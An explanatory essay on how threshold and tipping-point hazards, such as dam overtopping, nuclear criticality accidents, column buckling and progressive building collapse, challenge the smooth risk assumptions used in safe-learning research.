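# Threshold and tipping-point hazards as counterexamples to smooth risk models

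## What it means for risk to vary smoothly

In a smooth risk model, a small change in the situation changes the probability of catastrophe only a little. For example, if a robot has driven safely down a slope of ten degrees, a slope of eleven degrees should not be much more dangerous. Researchers often rely on such a model when they try to prove that a learning agent (a program or robot that improves with experience) will stay safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" as a technical term for any irreparable harm, including a crashed robotic vehicle or a serious medical error as well as a disaster that strikes a whole society.

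Several well-known hazards look like counterexamples to smooth risk models because a small change in one quantity seems to make a very large difference to the outcome. A pile of plutonium can start a runaway chain reaction when someone adds one more piece. A column can buckle under a slightly heavier load, and an earth dam can wash away once water runs over its top. A bank that was solvent on Monday can fail by Friday because its depositors expect one another to withdraw. An ice sheet may go on melting after the warming that started the melt has stopped. Whether these hazards contradict the smooth model depends on the exact definitions of "small" and "risk".

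### Risk, distance and slope

A risk function takes a situation and an action and returns the probability of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues use a payoff equal to 1 minus this risk, which is the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe at a given step if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a series of steps is the product of the payoffs, so small risks accumulate. An agent that runs a risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps survives them all with probability 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.37.

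A distance metric is a rule for measuring how far apart two situations are. The distance must be zero only when the situations are identical, it must be the same in both directions, and going through a third situation must never make it shorter. For water behind a dam, the obvious metric is the difference in water level in metres. For a patient or a street scene, a designer first has to turn the situation into a list of numbers, and then usually takes the straight-line distance between lists.

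With a metric in hand, continuity has a meaning. A risk function is continuous at a situation if, for every tolerance however tiny, there is some distance within which the risk stays inside that tolerance. This puts no limit on how small the distance may have to be. The Lipschitz constant, L, does: it is the largest amount by which a quantity can change per unit of distance between two situations. For a fixed action, if s and s′ are two situations and d(s, s′) is the distance between them, then

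|risk(s) − risk(s′)| ≤ L × d(s, s′).

Picture a graph with the water level along the bottom and the risk up the side. In a smooth model the line climbs gently, and L is its gradient at the steepest part. A steep slope is a line that runs nearly flat, shoots up within a few centimetres of water and flattens out again near the top. The pen never leaves the paper, and a large enough L still fits. At a jump the pen does leave the paper: the line stops at one height and resumes at another directly above it. Two levels a hair's breadth apart then differ in risk by a fixed amount, and no finite L fits, because a fixed rise divided by an ever smaller distance grows without limit. (Continuity alone does not guarantee a finite L either. A risk that grew with the square root of the depth above some mark would be continuous, but its graph would start out vertical.)

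### A water level of 8.0 metres

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir behind an earth dam. At a water level of 8.0 m the risk is 0.001, and the designer assumes that L is 0.01 per metre. Under that assumption, the risk at 8.5 m is at most 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.006. An agent that tolerates a risk of 0.006 will let the water rise to 8.5 m.

If the crest of the dam is at 8.4 m, then at 8.5 m water is pouring over an embankment that it can erode, and the true risk may be close to 1. The arithmetic was correct, but the assumed L was too small by a factor of 200, since a rise from 0.001 to 1 across half a metre needs an L of about 2 per metre. Observations below 8.4 m would not reveal this error if the risk stays almost flat up to the crest, because they would all be consistent with the assumed L.

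A more cautious designer could choose a larger L. The table shows the drawback for an agent that starts from 8.0 m and still tolerates a risk of 0.006.

| Distance over which the risk rises from 0.001 to 1 | L needed (per metre) | How far the agent may raise the water |
|---|---|---|
| No such rise (the designer's assumption) | 0.01 | 50 cm |
| 50 cm | 2 | 2.5 mm |
| 10 cm | 10 | 0.5 mm |
| 1 cm | 100 | 0.05 mm |
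| Zero (a jump) | No finite value | Not at all |

A steep slope satisfies the formal definition of smoothness, but only with an L so large that the agent can infer almost nothing from it. In practice, the last three rows are hard to tell apart.

### Why a learner wants the assumption

Most learning algorithms learn what an action does by trying it, which fails when the action may be deadly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem to a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions that it cannot tell apart. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent may miss the high reward if it tries neither, but it may never recover if it tries the wrong one.

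An agent learns slowly even from trials it can survive, because it observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. To conclude with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.001, an agent needs roughly 3,000 independent trials without an accident. It cannot run that many for every water level, let alone every street scene. It has to apply what it knows from situations it has already met, and the smoothness of risk justifies doing so.

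Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, are frank about this: to keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge is "an impossible task", they write, for example if the safety feature is discontinuous. A safety feature is a measurable quantity, such as water level or stress, that must stay on one side of a limit. Their agent starts from a few states that it knows to be safe and works outwards. It may add a new state s if some known state s′ satisfies

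r(s′) − ε − L × d(s, s′) > h,

where r is the safety feature, h is the limit and ε allows for error in measurement.

Smoothness here is a property of the feature, not of the probability of catastrophe. For the dam, the feature can be the height of the crest above the water, which falls by one metre for each metre the water rises, so L is 1. When the water is at 8.0 m, the crest is 0.4 m above it. With a limit of zero and an error of 0.05 m, the agent may go to any level below 8.35 m, which is the right answer. The sudden rise in risk causes no problem because the feature approaches its limit gradually and the designer knows where the limit is. Without such a feature, or if the plans show the crest in the wrong place, the protection is lost.

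Plaut and colleagues instead study an agent that can ask a mentor, a human or system that shows it which action to take. Their formal guarantees depend on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action for a similar situation is almost as good as its action for the present one, falling short by at most L times the distance between the two situations. They also consider an objection close to the dam example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, but the objection is that the risk could rise abruptly for any spot above 3 mm. They concede that the assumption may then fail for a naive encoding that treats size as a single number, but they reply that a better encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar.

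The reply is mathematically sound, since adding 100 m to the distance between any two water levels on opposite sides of the crest restores the original L of 0.01. But a designer who does this must already know where the crest is, which is what the agent had to infer. In the extreme case, a metric that puts every pair of different situations at distance 1 makes every risk function satisfy L = 1, and the agent learns nothing about one situation from another. Plaut and colleagues require less than a full encoding. Their agent doesn't have to know L, only to measure how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant one on which it has consulted the mentor. That makes the engineering easier, but the metric must still place 8.39 m and 8.41 m far apart.

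### The cliff-edge effect

Nuclear engineers have long called this problem a cliff-edge effect. The 2022 interim edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines it as an instance of "severely abnormal conditions" caused by "an abrupt transition from one status of ..." after a small deviation in a parameter or a small variation in an input. The 2007 edition already had the term, but only for nuclear power plants. Regulators took up the problem after the Fukushima Daiichi plant flooded in March 2011. France's nuclear safety authority, ASN (2011), ordered operators that May to report weak points and cliff-edge effects, with the first reports due by 15 September, and the IAEA revised its standard for plant design.

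Some of the work that followed is much like the reservoir example. In its review of French plants, ASN considered an hour of intense rain on a site whose drainage outlets were completely blocked, to find the flood levels at which cliff-edge effects begin.

The IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) illustrates the idea with fragility curves, which plot the probability of failure against the severity of a hazard. Each curve is therefore a risk function with one input. The curve for ordinary earthquake damage is gradual. With the spread that recent assessments typically find, shaking must become about 1.4 times as strong to raise the probability of failure from 1% to 10%. In widespread soil liquefaction, shaken ground loses its firmness and several safety systems fail together, so the curve "may approach a step function". Engineers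 may still draw it as a continuous curve with a very small spread. At one sixth of the usual spread, the same rise from 1% to 10% takes only about 5% more shaking.

According to the IAEA document, the probability of failure may jump but level off below 1, because the thickness of the soil layer limits how far the ground can sink. The document also describes how a plant can have a steep curve even when all its parts have gradual ones, if many parts have similar strengths and the failure of any one causes the plant to fail. With 100 independent parts, each with the ordinary gradual curve, the factor of 1.4 for the whole plant shrinks to about 1.2.

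### Thresholds, tipping points, irreversibility and nonlinearity

People use these words almost interchangeably, and the official definitions do not always clarify the differences. Nonlinearity is the weakest of them, meaning only that effects are not proportional to causes. Doubling a car's speed roughly quadruples its braking distance, for example, but there is no speed at which the outcome changes in kind. Up to any given top speed, a finite L limits how much braking distance can change per unit of speed, so a smooth model can still describe the relationship.

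A threshold is a value of an input at which the outcome changes in kind. Climate Words' *Tipping Point*, a glossary entry for general readers, illustrates a tipping point with the last drop that makes a glass overflow. The glass has a threshold, but it is a poor example of a tipping point because only about as much water spills as is added beyond the brim, and the spilling stops when the pouring stops.

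The same entry's other image, the Jenga tower that topples when a player removes a piece, fits better. Once the tower leans, its weight moves further off its base, which makes it lean more. This is a positive feedback, a process in which a change causes more change in the same direction. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedback carries it to a different state. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on such changes in nature and society, likewise defines tipping points mainly by self-perpetuating change and treats abruptness as common but not essential. An ice sheet could take centuries to melt after passing its tipping point, in which case the risk jumps when the ice sheet crosses the threshold, even though no change is visible then.

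Irreversibility is a separate property that requires neither a threshold nor a feedback. For example, a cook can't remove salt from a soup, even though each pinch changes the taste only slightly. The *tipping point* page of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, gives definitions that include failure to return to the earlier state. The climate panel's 2022 definition, which Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point* reproduces, describes systems as reorganising "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". This looser wording is preferable because it leaves open whether a given system can return.

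Some systems can return to their earlier state, but only by a different path. This is called hysteresis: undoing the cause does not undo the effect at the same point. A light switch, for example, stays on when the finger lets go, and turning it off takes a push in the other direction. Whether and how a change can be reversed determines how serious an error is for a learning agent. An agent that overfills a glass learns where the brim is and can use that information when it pours again. Overtopping an earth dam also shows the agent where the limit is, but it destroys the dam, so the agent cannot try again.

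## Nuclear criticality

When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, while others leak out of the material or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. Criticality is the balance point between a chain reaction that grows because enough neutrons split further nuclei and one that dies out because too few do. Because physicists can calculate what happens on either side of this point, criticality is a good test of whether a small change in a cause can make a very large change in the outcome.

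### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook, follows 1,000 neutrons through a reactor. They cause a few fissions while still moving fast, which raises their number to 1,040. Then 140 leak out, uranium-238 captures 180 as they slow down, another 100 leak out after slowing, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the resulting fissions release 1,000 new neutrons. Because k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and its power stays level.

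Below k = 1 the material is subcritical and each generation is smaller than the last. Above k = 1 it is supercritical and each generation is larger. Reactivity, ρ, expresses the distance from balance:

ρ = (k − 1) / k.

The amount of fissile material, its shape, what it is mixed with and what surrounds it all affect k, because each alters one of the losses in the example. If a worker pours a uranium solution into a tank, each cupful raises k slightly, and the cupful that takes k from 0.9999 to 1.0001 raises it no more abruptly than the one before.

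### A growth rate that passes through zero

How fast the reaction grows depends on a small minority of the neutrons. More than 99% of neutrons from fission are prompt, released almost at the instant a nucleus splits. The rest are delayed neutrons, which come from the decay of fragments of split nuclei, with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to almost a minute. They make up about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 and about 0.2% of those from plutonium-239. When k is only slightly above 1, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction alone, so growth has to wait for the delayed ones.

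The reactor period, τ, is the time in which power changes by a factor of e, about 2.718. For a constant reactivity well below the delayed fraction, the formula is

τ = (β − ρ) / (λ × ρ),

where β is the effective fraction of delayed neutrons and λ is the share of their parent fragments that decays each second. The U.S. Department of Energy works through a case with k = 1.0025, β = 0.0070 and λ = 0.10 per second. The reactivity is 0.0025 / 1.0025 = 0.00249, so the period is (0.0070 − 0.00249) / (0.10 × 0.00249) = 18.1 seconds. Power then doubles about every 12.5 seconds.

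The growth rate is 1 divided by the period, or λρ / (β − ρ). It is slightly negative just below k = 1, zero at k = 1 and slightly positive just above. The table keeps β and λ fixed and omits heating and outside neutron sources.

| k | Growth rate (per second) | Power after one hour, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9998 | −0.0028 | 1/22,000 |
| 0.9999 | −0.0014 | 1/160 |
| 1 | 0 | Unchanged |
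| 1.0001 | 0.0014 | 180 times |
| 1.0002 | 0.0029 | 40,000 times |
| 1.0025 | 0.055 | About 10⁸⁶ times |

The handbook uses a smaller λ when power is falling, which would slow the decline in the first two rows but not reverse it. The last entry is physically impossible, so something must stop the growth long before the hour is up.

A smooth model easily fits the middle column. Near k = 1, the growth rate changes by about 14 per second for each unit of k, so a finite L is enough. A smooth model fits the right-hand column much less well because growth compounds. If two reactions start at the same power, the one with k = 1.0001 has only about 0.3% more power than the one with k = 0.9999 after one second, but about 29,000 times as much after an hour. The required L increases with time, and over an unlimited time one reaction dies out while the other grows without bound.

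Criticality is a counterexample in which a smooth cause drives exponential growth and the eventual outcome changes abruptly. More neutrons produce more neutrons, and this positive feedback makes k = 1 a tipping point as well as a threshold. A designer could correctly assume that the growth rate varies smoothly with k, but assuming the same of the outcome an hour later would require an enormous Lipschitz constant L.

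### Prompt criticality

The period formula wrongly gives zero when ρ equals β because it leaves out the short time that prompt neutrons take to cause the next fissions. At this point, called prompt criticality, prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. Physicists measure reactivity in dollars, with one dollar equal to β, so the worked case above is about 36 cents.

Suppose the reactivity is instead 0.012, or about 1.7 dollars, and a neutron lasts 0.00006 seconds on average. Subtracting 0.0070 for the delayed neutrons, which arrive too late to matter, leaves a surplus of 0.005 per generation. The period on prompt neutrons alone is 0.00006 / 0.005 = 0.012 seconds. The reactivity is about five times that of the worked case, but the period is about 1,500 times shorter. An operator can respond when power doubles every 12.5 seconds, as in the worked case, but not when it doubles every 8 milliseconds.

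Even so, the period changes smoothly as reactivity passes one dollar. If all the delayed neutrons are treated as a single group, the full equation with the same constants gives a period of about 1.2 seconds at 90 cents, 0.3 seconds at one dollar and 0.08 seconds at 1.10 dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy writes that prompt criticality "does not signal a dramatic change in neutron behavior". Experiments also show no abrupt change at one dollar. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) draws on two French programmes that deliberately made solutions supercritical. The power followed much the same course whether reactivity peaked at 90 cents or at 1.10 dollars, with a sharp spike followed by smaller ones every 10 to 20 seconds. The sharp spike disappeared only when peak reactivity was about 50 cents or less.

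This steep but continuous stretch can span a tiny physical distance. In a 1956 experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, an estimated 1 mm of liquid depth separated critical from prompt critical in a wide, shallow tank. As the reaction sped up, the shutdown system dropped a neutron-absorbing cadmium sheet into the tank. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, waves from the falling sheet most likely caused the burst that followed, by meeting and briefly forming a shape well past prompt critical. A gauge of the liquid's average depth would not have shown this change in shape.

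### The accident record

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 criticality accidents, excluding those in large power reactors, such as Chernobyl. Thirty-eight happened in experiments or research reactors, where the staff meant to reach or approach criticality and usually worked behind shielding or at a distance. The other 22 happened in process plants, where nobody meant to approach criticality and workers could be within arm's length. These 22 accidents killed nine people. Twenty-one of the 22 accidents involved solutions or slurries, which need less fissile material to become critical and take the shape of whatever vessel they flow into. All 22 had several causes, and none was due to equipment failure alone.

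In 1968, workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, were removing a layer of plutonium-bearing organic liquid from a tank. They used hoses and a glass bottle, an improvised setup that the regulations prohibited. An operator emptied the bottle, which held about 17 litres, into a 60-litre vessel, and nothing happened. Then an operator refilled the bottle to nearly 20 litres and poured again. When almost all of the liquid was in the vessel, he saw a flash of light and felt a pulse of heat. He received an estimated 700 rem. Without treatment, a sudden dose of 400 to 500 rem kills about half of those exposed. He survived, but doctors amputated both his legs and one hand.

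A weaker burst followed more than an hour later, when the room was empty. The shift supervisor then tricked a colleague into leaving the area and went in alone, apparently to move the vessel or pour its contents down a drain. His actions set off a third burst, larger than the first two. He received about 2,450 rem and died about a month later.

An agent that generalised from the first pour would have had good reason to repeat it, since the bottle, the vessel and the type of liquid were all the same. But the amount already in the vessel had changed. A distance metric comparing individual pours would have placed the two close together, whereas k depended on their sum. Physicists can estimate how close a system is to criticality by counting neutrons as they add material, but nobody was doing so here.

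In 1965, an operator at the Mayak plant telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of a batch of residue numbered 1726. Through a misunderstanding, he received the result for batch 1826 and recorded it. Batch 1726 was 44% uranium, about 138 times the 0.32% in batch 1826. The next day, the dissolving vessel received more than seven times its permitted mass of uranium.

The alarms sounded that evening, and the reaction flared up 11 times in all. A senior engineer stopped it by going in and dropping crumpled cadmium foil into the vessel, which took about 20 seconds. Because alarms at different distances had gone off one after another instead of all together, investigators concluded that the reaction, though past k = 1, never reached the second threshold, prompt criticality. People had left promptly, and nobody received more than 0.3 rem.

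A correct L would not have prevented this accident. The two labels differed by a single digit, and the operator's records put the batch far below the limit, so a calculation of what the vessel could safely take would have used a wrong figure.

In 1999, workers at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were dissolving enriched uranium in batches. The approved procedure sent the solution to tall, narrow columns, from which many neutrons leak out, but these were awkward to drain, so the workers poured it into a wider tank instead. They added four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning. Near the end of the seventh, with 45 litres in the tank, the solution went critical and the alarms sounded. The same volume would have been far below critical in the columns.

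The first burst almost certainly passed prompt criticality. The reaction then settled to a lower level and continued for nearly 20 hours, until workers outside the building drained the tank's cooling jacket, whose water had been reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Two of the three men on the job died, 82 and 210 days after the accident. The authorities evacuated residents within 350 metres and, according to the IAEA, advised people within about 10 km to stay indoors for about a day. The plant's licence had stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event.

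The workers could at least have added up the uranium in the tank, but the amount of plutonium in a transfer vessel at Windscale, England, in 1970 would have been much harder to know. Each batch of solution that passed through the vessel was too dilute to become critical, but a layer of solvent trapped inside had been extracting a little plutonium from every batch, perhaps for as long as two years. The batch that set off the alarms probably added only 1% or 2% to the plutonium already there. McLaughlin and colleagues cite the accident as an example of how impractical it is to calculate the probability of a criticality accident for a specific process. Any risk function, smooth or not, depends on being able to calculate that probability.

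### Since 1999

Criticality accidents in process plants fell from about one a year in both the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 to about one every ten years from the mid-1960s. As of October 2020, Tokaimura was still the most recent one reported anywhere, according to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a paper by the Education Committee of the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear Criticality Safety Division.

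There has been at least one near miss since. *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017) describes how, in August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos laid eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. A few more rods nearby would have started a chain reaction.

An explosion in the White Sea on 8 August 2019 may also have been a criticality accident. It killed seven Russians who were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. An American official attributed it to "a nuclear reaction" (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*) and called it "a criticality accident" (The Washington Times, 2019). This is one government's assessment of another's secret weapon, and a year later the NCSD Education Committee did not count the explosion as a criticality accident.

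### When crossing the threshold does little harm

Reactor operators cross k = 1 at every start-up, because power can rise only while k is above 1. Crossing the threshold is therefore not a disaster in itself. The 22 accidents in process plants killed nine people, two of them at Tokaimura, so at least 14 of the accidents killed nobody. For people nearby, the probability of death jumps at the threshold but levels off below 1, much as it does when the ground under a nuclear plant liquefies.

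One reason is that a chain reaction tends to undo its own cause. It heats the material, which usually expands, and in a solution it also creates gas bubbles. Both let more neutrons escape. In fuel that contains uranium-238, heat also makes that isotope capture more neutrons. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a simple model in which reactivity falls in proportion to the energy released:

ρ(t) = ρ₀ − b × E(t),

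where ρ₀ is the initial reactivity, E(t) is the energy released so far and b is a constant for the system. If ρ₀ is well above β, power climbs until ρ has fallen to β. By the time the spike is over, ρ is as far below β as it began above it, so the spike has released a total energy of 2(ρ₀ − β) / b. Twice the excess over prompt criticality gives twice the energy, which is about as smooth a relationship as a designer could want.

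In practice, a burst's energy is proportional to the excess reactivity above prompt criticality only over a limited range. Los Alamos used Godiva, an almost solid assembly of uranium metal, to produce controlled bursts. At 4 or 5 cents above prompt criticality, power rose too quickly for the metal's expansion to keep up. Beyond that, the energy grew with the square of the excess and eventually with its cube, and shock damage began at 10 or 11 cents.

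TRIGA research reactors use the same effect on purpose. To make a pulse, the operator uses compressed air to shoot a control rod out of the core, which takes the reactor well past prompt criticality. Power can exceed 1,000 megawatts for a few hundredths of a second. The fuel contains zirconium hydride, and when this heats up, its hydrogen speeds up passing neutrons and makes them less likely to cause fission, which ends the pulse before any control rod needs to move.

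These pulses are safe because engineers designed the fuel around the feedback and put the core under several metres of water. A worker beside an open tank has neither protection. A burst of 10¹⁷ fissions releases about enough heat to bring ten litres of water to the boil, but the NCSD Education Committee puts the dose one foot away at about 20,000 rad, many times the fatal dose. The feedback also does not always end the reaction. At Tokaimura it limited the power, but the solution stayed critical until people intervened. At Chernobyl in 1986 the feedback was positive. Steam forming in the cooling channels raised the reactivity, which made the power climb faster.

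## Structural failure and dam overtopping

A slender column under load has a feedback much like that of a chain reaction. If the column bows slightly to one side, the load no longer acts straight down its middle, so it bends the column further, and the larger bow gives the load more leverage. The column's stiffness resists this bending, and in 1744 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler calculated the load at which stiffness is no longer enough to straighten the column.

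### Buckling

Take a column of length ℓ whose ends can pivot but cannot move sideways, and let w be its sideways deflection at height x. The load P acts at a distance w from the column's centre line, so it has a turning effect of P × w. The column resists in proportion to its curvature, w″. The two balance when

E × I × w″ + P × w = 0,

where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. A sine wave solves this equation. The deflection must be zero at both ends, so the simplest wave that fits is a single arch, and putting it into the equation leaves one possible load:

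Pₑ = π² × E × I / ℓ².

Below Pₑ, the only balanced shape is a straight column. The strength of the material does not appear in the formula, so a stronger steel with the same stiffness buckles at the same load. Length strongly affects that load because the formula squares it.

Suppose a column carries 90% of its buckling load, and a builder replaces it with one that is 6% longer but otherwise identical. The buckling load falls to 1/1.06², or 89%, of its old value, which is slightly less than the load on the column, so the column buckles. A column 5% longer would have stood, since the limit is about 5.4%.

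Real columns are never perfectly straight, which makes the buckling threshold less abrupt. Each millimetre of bow causes P/Pₑ millimetres of further bow, which in turn causes more. At 90% of the buckling load, the total bow is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the original. As with the multiplication factor k in a chain reaction, the total is finite only if P/Pₑ is below 1.

| Extra length | Load as a share of the buckling load | Final bow as a multiple of the original |
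|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10 |
| 2% | 93.6% | 16 |
| 4% | 97.3% | 38 |
| 5% | 99.2% | 129 |
| 6% | 101.1% | No finite value |

The table's right-hand column is accurate only while the bow stays small, and a steel column would usually bend permanently before reaching the values in the bottom row. Still, the bow grows visibly as the load approaches Pₑ, and engineers can use this growth to estimate the buckling load without reaching it.

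A perfectly straight column would give no such warning. It would stay straight up to Pₑ and then bow out by about 0.9ℓ√(P/Pₑ − 1), as long as the material stayed elastic. A 1% overload would push the middle of a 3 m column about 27 cm sideways. The bow is continuous in the load but grows with the square root of the overload, so no finite Lipschitz constant L fits.

Buckling is a counterexample to smooth risk models because a straight column stops being stable once the load exceeds the critical load Pₑ. Above Pₑ the column can in principle stay straight, like a pencil balanced on its point, but the slightest disturbance makes it buckle.

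### Snap-through and thin shells

Some structures do jump. Picture two springy struts that lean against each other to form a very flat roof. Pressing on the peak squeezes the struts, which push back harder, but as they flatten, less of their push points upwards. If the peak starts at height a above the supports and is now at height y, the load it can balance is

P = C × y × (a² − y²) / b³,

where b is half the span and C measures the stiffness of the struts. This load is largest when y is about 0.58a, and beyond that point the roof has no balanced position nearby. With a starting height of 10 cm, the peak sinks smoothly by 4.2 cm. The slightest extra load then sends it down another 17.3 cm, to a new balance 11.5 cm below the supports.

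Engineers call this snap-through, and it also makes the button on a jam-jar lid click. The struts also show hysteresis. When the load is removed, they settle 10 cm below the supports, and snapping them back takes an upward pull as strong as the original push.

Thin curved shells, such as drinks cans and rocket fuel tanks, can also lose strength abruptly as they start to buckle. According to *Introduction to Mechanics and Structures*, a set of 2026 lecture notes, shells under outside pressure often collapse suddenly, with little warning. In the notes, the buckling pressure of a long cylinder is proportional to the cube of the ratio of wall thickness to radius. Corrosion that thins the wall by 10% therefore lowers the buckling pressure by 27%.

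Formulas of this kind assume a perfect shape, and real shells can buckle at a far lower pressure or load than they predict. Engineers describe the shortfall with a knockdown factor, κ, which is the actual buckling pressure or load divided by the predicted one. Derveni, Choquart and colleagues (2024), in *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength*, cite experiments on metal spheres in which κ rose from about 0.05 to about 0.86 as the experimenters eliminated severe defects.

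Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, explained why in his doctoral thesis of 1945. A column that has started to buckle can still carry slightly more than Pₑ, so a small flaw costs it little. A shell that has started to buckle can carry much less than before, so a flaw that starts the process early also lowers the greatest load the shell can reach. For a cylinder squeezed end to end, with ripples in the most damaging pattern, Koiter's theory gives approximately

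(1 − κ)² = 2.5 × δ × κ,

where δ is the depth of the ripples divided by the thickness of the wall. Ripples only 1% as deep as the wall is thick remove about 15% of the strength. In a drinks can, that is about a thousandth of a millimetre. Ripples ten times as deep remove 39%. For very small flaws the loss grows with the square root of their depth, so strength falls most steeply right next to perfection.

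Derveni and colleagues simulated small rubber hemispheres with random sets of dimples to see which flaws matter. One with 13 dimples buckled at 0.44 of the ideal pressure. That figure stayed the same when they removed the shallowest dimples until only the deepest was left, but rose to 0.93 when they removed the deepest ones until only the shallowest was left. Measuring the average dimple would therefore have revealed little about when the shell would fail.

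In the same simulations, deepening a single dimple of standard width reduced κ to about 0.45, after which making it deeper had almost no further effect. *Probabilistic buckling of imperfect hemispherical shells containing a distribution of defects* (2022) reports that models predict strength accurately when engineers know the exact shape of a flaw. Otherwise, engineers rely on averages and lower limits from past tests, as NASA has largely done. For cylinders, *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) traces large differences in strength to small local differences in the shape of a defect. A distance metric that ignored those details would treat a strong shell and a weak one as almost the same.

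### Progressive collapse

A structure can also fail because one broken part overloads the next. Suppose ten hangers share a load of 100 tonnes equally, and each can hold 11 tonnes. If one breaks, the other nine have to hold 11.1 tonnes each, and they all break. If each could hold 11.2 tonnes, only the first would break. The parts have to be stronger when the load shifts mainly to the nearest ones. If the two neighbours of the broken hanger split its 10 tonnes, each has to hold 15.

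This is a counterexample through spreading overload. A 2% difference in the strength of every hanger decides whether one breaks or ten do.

On 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in east London, struck a match to light her stove and set off a gas explosion. The blast pushed out wall panels that supported the corner of the building. The floors above fell, and their weight brought down the corner below, almost to the ground. Four people died, though the tenant survived. The official inquiry found that the explosion had not been exceptionally violent. From 1970, British building regulations required taller blocks to limit the collapse that follows the loss of a single part.

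Much of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed without an explosion on 24 June 2021, after standing for 40 years. The collapse killed 98 people. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published its technical findings on 22 June 2026. Its investigators examined two dozen scenarios and ruled out causes including sinkholes, nearby construction and a roofing project. They concluded that the collapse most likely began in the concrete deck around the pool, where two connections between the slab and the columns beneath it failed about three weeks before the building fell.

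NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026) describes this type of failure, called punching shear. The slab bends down around a column and cracks diagonally until the crack is too wide to transmit the load. The column then appears to punch through the slab. Here the surrounding slab held up the damaged area at first, but it passed the load to neighbouring connections that were also too weak.

Most of the weakness was there from the start. In some places the design provided less than half the strength that the building code required. The builders also set the upper layer of steel about 5 cm below the surface instead of 2 cm, and typically ran fewer bars over the columns than the drawings showed. Later owners added paving, and for years the deck held heavy planters that were not on the drawings. NIST found no specific event that triggered the failure. Corrosion most likely used up what remained of the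 safety margin, the distance between where a system operates and where it fails.

The warning signs were small. About three weeks before the collapse, a gate on the deck jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch. Two weeks later it jammed again after a drop of about an inch. Water began to run down a nearby column, and a planter came away from the deck.

On the last night at Champlain Towers, the failure spread in minutes. A driver parked in the garage nine minutes before the tower fell, and no witness there reported a fallen slab. Part of the deck had already collapsed when the first emergency call came just after 1:16 a.m. As the rest of the deck fell, it tore concrete out of two joints at the foot of the tower. When NIST loaded full-scale copies of such a joint with about 295 tonnes and pulled the deck away, the joint lost its strength and the column began to drop.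 In the tower this happened shortly after 1:22 a.m., and the middle of the building dragged down the east side.

Corrosion is gradual, and a model that tracked only the thickness of the steel would have shown nothing unusual in June 2021. The change was abrupt because of how the parts shared their load.

### When water passes over a dam

Flow over a dam grows continuously from zero. For a long, flat crest, the flow per metre of crest is about

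q = 1.7 × H × √H

cubic metres per second, where H is the height of the lake above the crest in metres. In other words, flow grows with depth to the power 1.5. A depth of 0.1 m gives 0.05 cubic metres per second, and 0.5 m gives 0.60. The curve starts out flat, so a smooth model fits it easily.

When water flows over an earth dam, it speeds up as it runs down the downstream side and starts to carry away soil. Engineers often assume that the rate of erosion is zero until the drag of the water passes a critical value, and then rises in proportion to the excess. Under this assumption, the slope of the erosion curve changes abruptly at the critical value, but the rate itself doesn't jump. In clay-rich soil, erosion commonly cuts a step into the downstream side, and the step moves back towards the lake. As long as some of the crest is intact, the flow still depends only on the height of the lake.

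The feedback begins when erosion lowers the crest. Suppose the lake stands 0.1 m above the crest and the water cuts a notch 0.4 m deep. The lake now stands 0.5 m above the bottom of the notch, so the flow through each metre of its width is 11 times as large, although the lake has not risen. The stronger flow cuts faster, and the sides of the notch fall in and widen it. The breach stops growing only when the lake runs low or the water reaches something too hard to erode.

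An earth dam is thus a counterexample in which water passes a barrier and starts a feedback. The reservoir example placed the whole jump in risk at a crest height of 8.4 m, but the tipping point also depends on how long the water flows, how well the soil resists erosion and whether grass protects the slope. A dam may survive a shallow overflow that ends within an hour but fail in one that lasts all night. Morris and Goff (2026) write in *Briefing*, a note on erosion research, that understanding these processes better has been a leading priority for the past decade.

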